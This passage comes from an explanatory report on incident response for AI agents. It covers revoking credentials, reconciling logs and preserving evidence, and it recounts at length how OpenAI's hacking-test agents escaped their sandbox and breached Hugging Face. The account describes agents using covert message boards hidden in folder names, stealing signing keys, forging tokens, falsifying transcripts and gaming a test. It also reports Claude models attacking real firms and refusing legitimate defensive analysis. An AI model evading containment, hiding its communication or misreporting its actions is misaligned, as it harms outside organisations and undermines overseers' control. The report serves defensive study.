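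Besides changing Drift's own credentials, customers had to replace any API key they had given Drift, at the service that had issued it. They also had to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys that staff or clients had pasted in. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. It also changed the credentials for all its third-party internet services.

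The work of replacing credentials then spread to companies that may never have used Drift. Cloudflare urged its customers to replace any secrets they had shared in a support case, and Brightcove's *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025) gave its customers the same advice.

According to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*, Salesforce restored its connections to Salesloft's other products first and left Drift disconnected. Drift came back online on 16 September.

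### What revocation misses

Revoking a token leaves any other route into the system open. An agent that can administer a service may have created accounts or API keys there, and these usually keep working after the token is revoked. In the Drift case, the intruder added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. Changing the stolen password or key would not have removed the guest user or the workflows.

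Copied secrets are harder to list, because the only trace of reading one may be an ordinary request for a record. It is safest to assume that the agent copied every secret it could read. That may mean replacing hundreds of keys, so it makes sense to start with those that can move money, delete data or create further accounts.

A web session can also stay open after a password change or a token revocation if the service manages sessions separately. Cloudflare removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions partly to keep the thieves from getting back in through old sessions. Larsen and colleagues advised Salesforce customers to set time limits on sessions for the same reason.

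Sub-agents' tokens have to be revoked separately from the parent agent's. Some will expire quickly, and one example in Jones and colleagues' standard lasts only a minute. But the standard also lets an authorisation server issue a refresh token for work that has to continue after the original credential expires. A sub-agent with a refresh token can keep renewing its access long after the company has revoked its parent agent's access.

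A stolen signing key is the most serious case. The authorisation server signs self-contained tokens with this key, and services accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can make tokens for any user, with any expiry date. The server has no record of these forged tokens, so responders can't look them up and revoke them. The company has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one, which also cancels every legitimate token signed with it. If one service still accepts the old key, the intruder can come back, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

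### The order of steps

The order in which responders cancel credentials matters because an agent can replace some of them faster than a person can cancel them. If responders cancel an access token but leave the refresh token, the agent may use it to get a new access token seconds later.

1. Stop the agent and its sub-agents, and block the authorisation server and any credential store from issuing them new credentials.
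2. List the credentials they held, used or created, and save the evidence that revocation might erase.
3. If a signing key may have leaked, replace it and make every service reject the old one.
4. Revoke refresh tokens and API keys, then any access tokens the services can cancel, and close open sessions.
5. Remove accounts, keys and automated jobs that the agent created, and replace the secrets it could read.
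6. Test each old credential with a harmless request, and watch for further use until the last token would have expired.
7. Clean the agent's memory, files and sources, secure the system that will hold the new credentials, and only then issue them, with narrower permissions than before.

Listing every credential can take days, so when an agent or a thief is still doing damage, responders should revoke the credentials they know about and finish the list afterwards. The test in step 6 matters because the server's reply alone doesn't prove that a token has stopped working. OpenAI likewise tells companies to verify that they have contained access issued earlier and any work the agent delegated.

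Watching for further use of an agent's credentials is easier if the agent normally connects from known IP addresses. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat any successful login with a Drift token from another address as suspect. This check wouldn't catch a hijacked agent that still runs on its usual machine, since its calls come from a known address.

### Disabling the agent or the user

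An agent often acts with a particular employee's authority. Disabling only the agent lets that employee keep working, which is useful when the employee knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. It also avoids interrupting other software that runs under the employee's account. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority, which would usually mean only the agent's.

A service can block an agent without also blocking its user only if it can tell the two apart. Drift had its own user account in Salesforce, so Cloudflare could disable that account. If an agent impersonates an employee or works through the employee's open browser, its calls look like the employee's. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that current standards lack a consistent way to show who is acting for whom. Under this draft, each token would separately name the software, the user who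 granted the authority and the agent using it. A service could then refuse the agent and still admit the user.

Disabling the user's account is the safer choice if the agent could have read the user's password, taken over an open session, or changed the account's recovery settings. It's also sensible when nobody can yet tell which of the account's actions the agent took. The lockout can be short, since responders can close all the user's sessions, reset the password, check the recovery settings, and then let the user back in without restoring the agent's access.

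Disabling the user's account doesn't guarantee that the agent loses access. A self-contained token issued in the user's name can keep working until it expires, and an API key the agent created may not depend on the user's account. Responders therefore have to revoke the agent's own credentials whether or not they disable the user's account. If the agent had its own identity and couldn't access the user's login, locking out the user as well adds little protection and may delay the response.

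## How were OpenAI's agents contained after they entered Hugging Face in July 2026?

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI revoked the credentials of AI agents that had taken over one of its internal servers, and it rebuilt the server within hours. By 8 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet. By 11 July, they were running commands on computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping them only on 19 July and learned the next day whose systems they had entered.

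The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They escaped their isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. They entered Hugging Face by using credentials its users had exposed online and by exploiting flaws in how it processed datasets. OpenAI was the model provider, agent platform and deployer, so no other company could stop the agents. Hugging Face was the affected service.

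OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of the response. It is the company's own version of events, though OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

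OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked harmless. But the agents had gained administrator rights in Artifactory the day before and created accounts for themselves. They used that control until 4 July, when their activity overloaded the server and it failed.

Staff had also seen the message board once before. In late May, an internal team watched an agent use it and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. Two groups of employees therefore knew about the board by the end of June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next stage of the response either did not know about it or did not understand what it meant.

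### Why the first containment failed

On 5 July, responders looking into the outage found an unauthorised administrator account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took Artifactory offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. It no longer gave every agent the same login, and it blocked the method they had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

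An agent reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the agents were looking for any way in and soon found another flaw in Artifactory. They also found a way to leave messages without logging in, so revoking their credentials didn't stop the messages. They had previously written their notes in files, and now they wrote them in the names of folders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild had wiped the old message board only as a side effect. The people in charge hadn't grasped the board's importance, so they had little reason to make sure the new server couldn't host another.

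Rebuilding a server also does not change the model. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings and had learned to improvise ways of contacting other agents. After the rebuild, OpenAI put agents running on this model back to work on the same test, so they had the same habits and the same incentive to cheat as before. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

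OpenAI could still have caught the agents by watching more closely. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the company added no monitoring able to detect further attacks through Artifactory. The criticism seems fair, because responders had found an administrator-level takeover of that server. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for.

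### Hugging Face cuts the network

The agents first ran their own commands at Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took less than 13 hours to get from the first server to administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's own reconstruction. The security team cut network access on 13 July, and the last recorded agent action was at 14:14 UTC.

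By then, the attack may already have been weakening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's invitation for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack and that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why the runs ended. The cut still mattered because other agents were copying Hugging Face's source code on 13 July.

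Cutting the network protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for six more days. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face either, because they had left small programs on its servers that fetched and carried out new instructions, and had copied its credentials to places outside its control.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had closed the route the agents used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had also revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. The agents had collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, staff messaging and the company's private network, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens too,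 and it informed the police. At that point it still didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used.

Hugging Face rebuilt far more of its systems than anyone could prove were damaged, in large part because responders didn't know which machines were safe. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation. Lee co-wrote a study of the incident that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. The agents had scattered pieces of test code across the machines, and responders couldn't tell these from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. But the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym and related test material, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*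 (Schneier, 2026).

The agents had spread over a weekend, so Hugging Face also changed its alert system to page a responder within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On the morning of 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server and stole its signing key. Hugging Face shut the agents out a few hours later, but OpenAI didn't notice the Artifactory break-in for six days.

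At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory's identities, the accounts the server uses in OpenAI's cloud. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, the agents gained control of much of the research environment.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
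| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security sensors |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of the machine on which an Artifactory server ran |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | A program with high privileges, and shortly afterwards a second one that opened a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account in Artifactory |
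| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Control of test connections that other agents were using |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | The answer to one of the test problems |

The agents also became administrators of a whole cluster. They used the access they gained that day to set up public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. One agent solved its assigned problem three minutes before the stop began.

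Stopping the agents within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented them from reading the secrets. Because the agents had read them, responders had to treat all 956 as stolen. The credentials for the security sensors are the most worrying, since an intruder might use them to interfere with responders' tools. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so.

### How leftover keys let another model back in

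Some of the agents active on 19 July didn't need to break into Artifactory, because earlier agents had left the stolen signing key, in encrypted form, in its cache, where the server keeps copies of packages it has fetched. The earlier agents had also left the means to decrypt the key and code for forging access tokens. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read it without logging in.

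In a separate test run, agents running on a different research model found this material. They decrypted the key and forged an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted because its signature was valid.

This happened on OpenAI's own server, not at Hugging Face, and it shows that stopping the agents that did the original damage can help very little. If OpenAI had ended all of their runs on 18 July and shut down the model behind the Hugging Face attack, another model could still have found the key in the cache. Deleting the administrator accounts that agents had created would not have been enough either, since anyone with the key could make new ones. OpenAI needed to replace the signing key and clear the cache, but it didn't yet know about the theft.

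The rebuild on 6 July couldn't have prevented this, because the agents didn't steal the key until 13 July. The failure was that nobody detected the theft when it happened.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed it. As a worried customer, it asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

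In the investigation that began on 19 July, responders discovered that the agents had been storing files in someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files responders preserved from that account included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

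The matching credentials were not conclusive, because two separate thieves can steal the same credential. Hugging Face's investigators had better evidence, because they had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. If they had already found that name by 17 July, and the two companies had shared their findings, OpenAI could have started looking for its agents two days before the agents read the 956 secrets.

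In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that this discovery concerned the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had detected its intruder, shut it out and announced the break-in without OpenAI's help.

### The second clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (groups of running programs that a cluster manages as one unit) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The administrator account from 16:48 the previous day lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first runs began to stop.

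OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. This time it also blocked whole categories of activity. By the end of 20 July, nobody could start ExploitGym. OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment and blocked its agents from Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. These measures were far more disruptive than those of 5 July, but they didn't depend on knowing which flaw the agents would try next.

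Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the research model's family and locked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 28 July, it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. On 29 July, ten days after the first stop, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that was still handling a little traffic. A company that trains models can have many saved versions in use by different teams, so it needs a list of them before an incident.

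In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services run by other companies during the Hugging Face incident, and that it would notify the services' owners. The agents had used two of these accounts to relay traffic or store data and had only read from the other two. At Organization 1, OpenAI arranged to save the files the agents had made public before removing them.

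### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI has since changed its rules for deciding when to stop a run. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem in an agent's written reasoning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

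Under this rule, an immediate page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. If the notification had also taken its full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, still before the agents read them. This assumes the system would have rated the alert as severe and staff could have stopped every run at once. OpenAI says it is still building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

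The rule might have made even more difference on 27 June, when responders asked whether they needed to stop the run and decided that they did not. Responders must now pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false. But in a hacking test, somebody could still dismiss real misconduct as part of the exercise, so OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised contact between agents, both of which employees had seen by the end of June.

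OpenAI also says it will specify which teams must join a response and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told, and approve a restart. Lee and his co-authors similarly recommend that every agent have a named human owner and that someone already have authority to shut it down when an incident begins.

Requiring approval for restarts may prove the most useful of these measures. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after closing the known flaw, without understanding why agents had attacked Artifactory. After the second clean-up, it said that each kind of work would need its own clearance, with limits on network access and added monitoring. Even the less risky hacking tests did not resume automatically.

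### Criticism from outside

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) emphasises that OpenAI took a week to learn of its agents' break-in, and argues that real-time monitoring is needed to prevent an attack on a bank or a hospital. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert IANS interviewed, welcomes the August report but thinks it makes OpenAI look worse because it reveals so many missing controls. She also faults the company for giving other defenders little practical advice. The report recommends several independent layers of protection, but gives much less guidance on how another company should respond to such an attack.

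Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. At the state level, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

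Outsiders have had little chance to check how well OpenAI responded. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation, its repairs and the attack of 19 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Neither Wijk and colleagues' study nor OpenAI's report explains why it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July.

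## How do responders find everything an agent did in other organisations' systems?

Once an agent has stopped and lost its access, responders need a list of everything it did, but no single record contains all of it. The agent's log contains its requests and the replies it got, but doesn't always show whether a request took effect. Each affected service has a log of its own actions, but that log often doesn't show which requests came from an agent or what task they belonged to. Responders therefore have to match the agent's log against each service's log.

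An action that appears in both the agent's log and the service's log usually took effect. A request that appears only in the agent's log may have failed, may still be waiting to run, or may be a kind the service doesn't log. An entry that appears only in the service's log may be the user's own work, or it may come from a script or account the agent left behind.

### Matching a request to its effect

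Responders can match records most reliably by request identifier, a unique label that both sides store with the request. The idempotency keys described earlier can serve as one. Emails carry a message ID, and many payments carry a reference that the sender chose.

A request identifier covers only one step, and a single request often sets off others, as when a travel site calls a payment company, which calls a bank. The Trace Context web standard links these steps by giving each request a header with a 16-byte trace ID and an 8-byte ID for the step that made the call. Each service passes on the same trace ID and replaces the step ID with its own. An investigator with all the services' logs can then reconstruct the order of events. In practice the trace often breaks between companies, because the standard lets a service start a new one for requests from outside. Investigators can still follow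 the chain if that service stores the old trace ID with the new one.

Without a shared label, responders have to match on the account, the time and the content of the request. Time alone is weak evidence. If the agent's and the service's clocks can differ by up to ε and the service takes up to Δ to act, a request that the agent logs at time t can appear in the service's log at any point from t − ε to t + Δ + ε. When ε is 2 seconds and Δ is 6, that window is 10 seconds long, and an agent that makes 100 calls a minute makes about 17 in it. Responders can usually tell these calls apart by a recipient or an invoice number, but they can't do so if all 17 are identical searches of the same database.

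### Telling the agent from its user

If an agent and an employee share an account, the service's log records everything as the employee's activity. The internet address, the name of the software and the speed of the requests can help tell them apart, but an agent working in the employee's own browser may have the same address and software name. The employee can help by going through the unmatched entries while they still remember what they did.

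Agents can also be hard to tell apart. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login for its package server, Artifactory, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent had made a request. At Hugging Face, the agents stole a signing key and issued themselves valid tokens, according to noze. Agents also sent some requests through third parties. One got a public screenshot service to fetch data from Hugging Face and return it as a picture, so the request would have come from the service's address.

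### The accounts agent's payments and emails

The accounts agent from the earlier example paid three invoices and emailed a price list to 40 suppliers. Suppose the agent and an employee both used the company's bank login, and two of the agent's requests got no reply. The two sets of logs might then match up like this.

| Agent's log | Service's log | What responders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1 and 3: request sent, success reported | Two payments with the same references | The agent made both payments |
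| Invoice 2: request sent, no reply | One payment with the same reference | The agent made this payment too, but never learned of it |
| Nothing | A fourth payment from the same login | Probably the employee's, so ask them |
| 39 emails: requests sent, success reported | 39 messages with the same message IDs | The suppliers' mail servers accepted them |
| One email: no reply, then a second request, success reported | Two messages to the same supplier | The supplier received the price list twice |

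Responders would have been unsure about the second invoice if they had only the agent's log, and with only the bank's log it would have looked as if the agent had made four payments. The references matter most if the clocks disagree. If the agent's machine runs two minutes slow, it might log the request for invoice 2 at 14:03 while the bank records the payment at 14:05. If the employee paid a bill for the same amount at 14:03 by the bank's clock, responders who matched on time and amount would pick the employee's payment, and the company would try to recall the wrong one.

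The mail service's log doesn't record what happened to the price list after it reached the suppliers' systems. Only the suppliers can tell the company who read it, or whether one of the 40 addresses was a mailing list that passed it on to more people.

### What services and deployers would need to record

Services mostly log which account took an action rather than which agent. Amazon's CloudTrail, for instance, logs activity in its customers' cloud accounts, including the identity used, the time, the IP address, the operation and often a request ID. But by default it doesn't log reads of individual stored files, so a customer who hasn't turned on that logging may not be able to tell which files an agent copied.

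*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. If a bank stored this identifier with each payment, it could tell an agent's payments from an employee's and find out whom to contact about them. This would complement the draft token format described earlier, which names the agent and the user separately.

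Such identifiers would help most when an agent makes an honest mistake under its own name. They would have helped much less at Hugging Face, where the agents used other people's credentials. An agent in that position has no reason to identify itself, and a service can't easily tell an unlabelled agent from a person. Identifiers also create a privacy risk, since services could compare them to track a user's activity across sites.

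In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that incident reports are based largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and to give these to investigators on request. These records would make it much easier to work out whether an incident came from the system itself, its circumstances (such as a planted instruction) or an error in the agent's reasoning. But even a complete agent log isn't enough to confirm what happened at a service that kept no record.

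### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions by OpenAI's agents, in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents had taken over a program on an outside cloud service and used it as their base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that base, which gave it an unusual advantage. According to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes, it translated these logs into individual commands and matched them with records from its own dataset servers and programming interface.

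With only its own records, Hugging Face would have missed much of the attack. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The retrieved logs are also incomplete because they cover only what passed through one base, and the agents used other routes too.

The agents did far less damage than the number of their actions suggests. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). It also quotes one of Hugging Face's investigators as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. A responder who read only the agents' requests might have spent days looking for deletions that never happened.

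Hugging Face used language models to go through the logs, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days, though it gives no direct comparison. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, which the models helped to decode. According to noze, decoding the traffic with the agents' own key turned up four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it might have left three-quarters of those secrets in use.

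Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but they refused because the work involved sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. That seems sensible, since a responder can't wait for a provider to review a refusal while stolen credentials still work.

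### What logs can rule out

Hugging Face also had to establish what the agents had not done, and its evidence for this varies in strength. It checked that its published packages and software images matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. A match is very strong evidence that nobody altered the file, even if the logs are incomplete.

The evidence about copied data is weaker. The agents read an internal database, and Hugging Face used network flow logs to rule out bulk copying. Flow logs record how much data moved between two addresses, but not what it was, so they can't rule out a small transfer. OpenAI's report describes a script that sent out limited results from the database.

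A search that finds nothing is the weakest evidence. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in its code. But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to change it, which set off an automated test. The proposal was later closed and its branch deleted, OpenAI says. Both accounts can be true if the review looked only at what was left in the repository. Such a review can miss a change that somebody has since removed, even if the change had already caused a program to run.

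The victim's logs also reveal little about an agent's motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages at OpenAI, think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Motive affects where responders look, because an agent after the answers would go for datasets, while one studying the scorer would also want source code. The agents did download four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

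The agents' own records aren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale, such as making one command look like another. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, to analyse the transcripts. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. noze recommends keeping an agent's log somewhere the agent can't reach. An independent log at the affected service gives responders another way to catch false entries.

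### Searching when no victim has complained

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know whether its agents had any victims. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, it began searching its own hacking tests for agents that might have reached real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

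In four of the runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one. The sixth run produced a malicious software package.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. By then, a company that deletes its access logs after 90 days could already have lost the entries it needed to check Anthropic's account of the incident.

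The review also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed those tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

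Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The assessment also leaves out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of a Claude model.

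Looking for network addresses first was a good choice, because an agent's description of its actions can be misleading and a real company's address in the log is much harder to dismiss. The model that published the malicious package kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed this incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning.

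Reviewing a known incident again can also reveal more effects. In July, Anthropic reported that the runs against the company with the same name had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records. The company needs to know about the deletions because it has to restore deleted records, whereas it would treat copied data as a leak.

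METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators need complete transcripts, among other things. On 31 August, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic's first scan is a reason to treat that result as provisional.

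### When effects spread through downloads

The malicious package was harder to trace because the agent didn't choose its victims. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, so that its fictional target would install it. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these companies, unknown to the agent when it uploaded the package, leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database.

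When an agent makes a payment or sends an email, its log records the recipient. Here the log contains an upload to PyPI, and it shows victims only if their machines sent something back. A machine that ran the package behind a strict firewall might send nothing. The registry's download records include copies that nobody ran and can miss copies obtained elsewhere. Many companies install software through a server that fetches each package once and passes it on to many machines, as OpenAI's Artifactory did. The registry may then record one download even if 50 machines have the package, and the server may keep supplying the package after the registry has removed it.

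Responders therefore have to start from the package rather than from the agent's account. They can publish its name, version numbers and digests so that anyone can search their own machines for it. This agent had published three versions, and responders need a digest for each. Anthropic gave identifying details to PyPI's team, which was better placed than Anthropic to know who had downloaded the package. Each system that ran the package then needs its own investigation of what the code did there, which credentials it could read, and whether anyone has used them since.

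Fortunately, the systems that installed the package were security scanners, whose owners expect to run malware and had most likely isolated them from other systems. If 15 ordinary companies had installed it instead, they would have had little reason to look for it until somebody told them its name.

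## Should evidence be saved before the damage is undone?

The records that show what an agent did can disappear within hours, and repairs often destroy them, but harm can grow while responders make copies. Responders can usually avoid this conflict by first cutting off the agent's access, which destroys little evidence, then saving the records, and repairing the damage last.

### Evidence that doesn't last

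Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with working memory and ending with archived storage. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems, starting with the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite, and ending with the training data. The most important evidence after an agent incident falls mainly between these two.

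| Evidence | How it disappears |
|---|---|
| The context, meaning all the text the model received for a decision | It usually goes when the request ends, unless someone logged it |
| Requests and replies in transit | Only a recording that was already running can catch them |
| The agent program's working memory, including actions queued there | It goes when the program stops |
| The disk of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works | A reset or rebuild erases it |
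| Runtime logs | The software may delete old ones automatically |
| The agent's saved memory and reference documents | The agent and its users keep changing them |
| The exact model version, prompt and settings | The provider updates or retires the model, or the deployer edits the prompt |

No single party can save all the evidence. A deployer typically has the prompts and logs but not the model, and an outside investigator may start with only the agent's visible outputs.

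*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines what OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, leaves on a disk. When it starts, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so someone who restarts it two days after an incident to see what went wrong may delete the logs of that incident. By default, it keeps each entry in its list of sub-agent runs for only about 60 minutes.

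The session transcripts last longer. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file. The transcripts record messages, tool calls and results, and mark each point where the software compacted the conversation. In a case like Yue's, an investigator could use these marks to find where the instruction to wait may have been lost. But OpenClaw doesn't save the exact context the model received, so the investigator would have to infer it.

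### Why rerunning the agent may not help

If the context is gone, giving the agent the same task again may not reproduce what it did. In the OpenClaw study, the same request for a reminder sometimes led the agent to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of periodic tasks, even though the researchers had fixed every setting they could. Runs differ because model outputs are partly random, the agent's memory files change between runs, and outside services return different responses.

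The model may also have changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider can update or retire a model without telling anyone, and that an outside investigator usually can't check whether the model under test is the one that caused the harm. They call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links each behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

A rerun can still show that an explanation is possible. If the agent misbehaves in most runs with a suspicious document and in none without it, the document is a likely cause. Responders should run such tests with simulated tools, because an agent with real tools could make the same payment again.

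### How repairs destroy evidence

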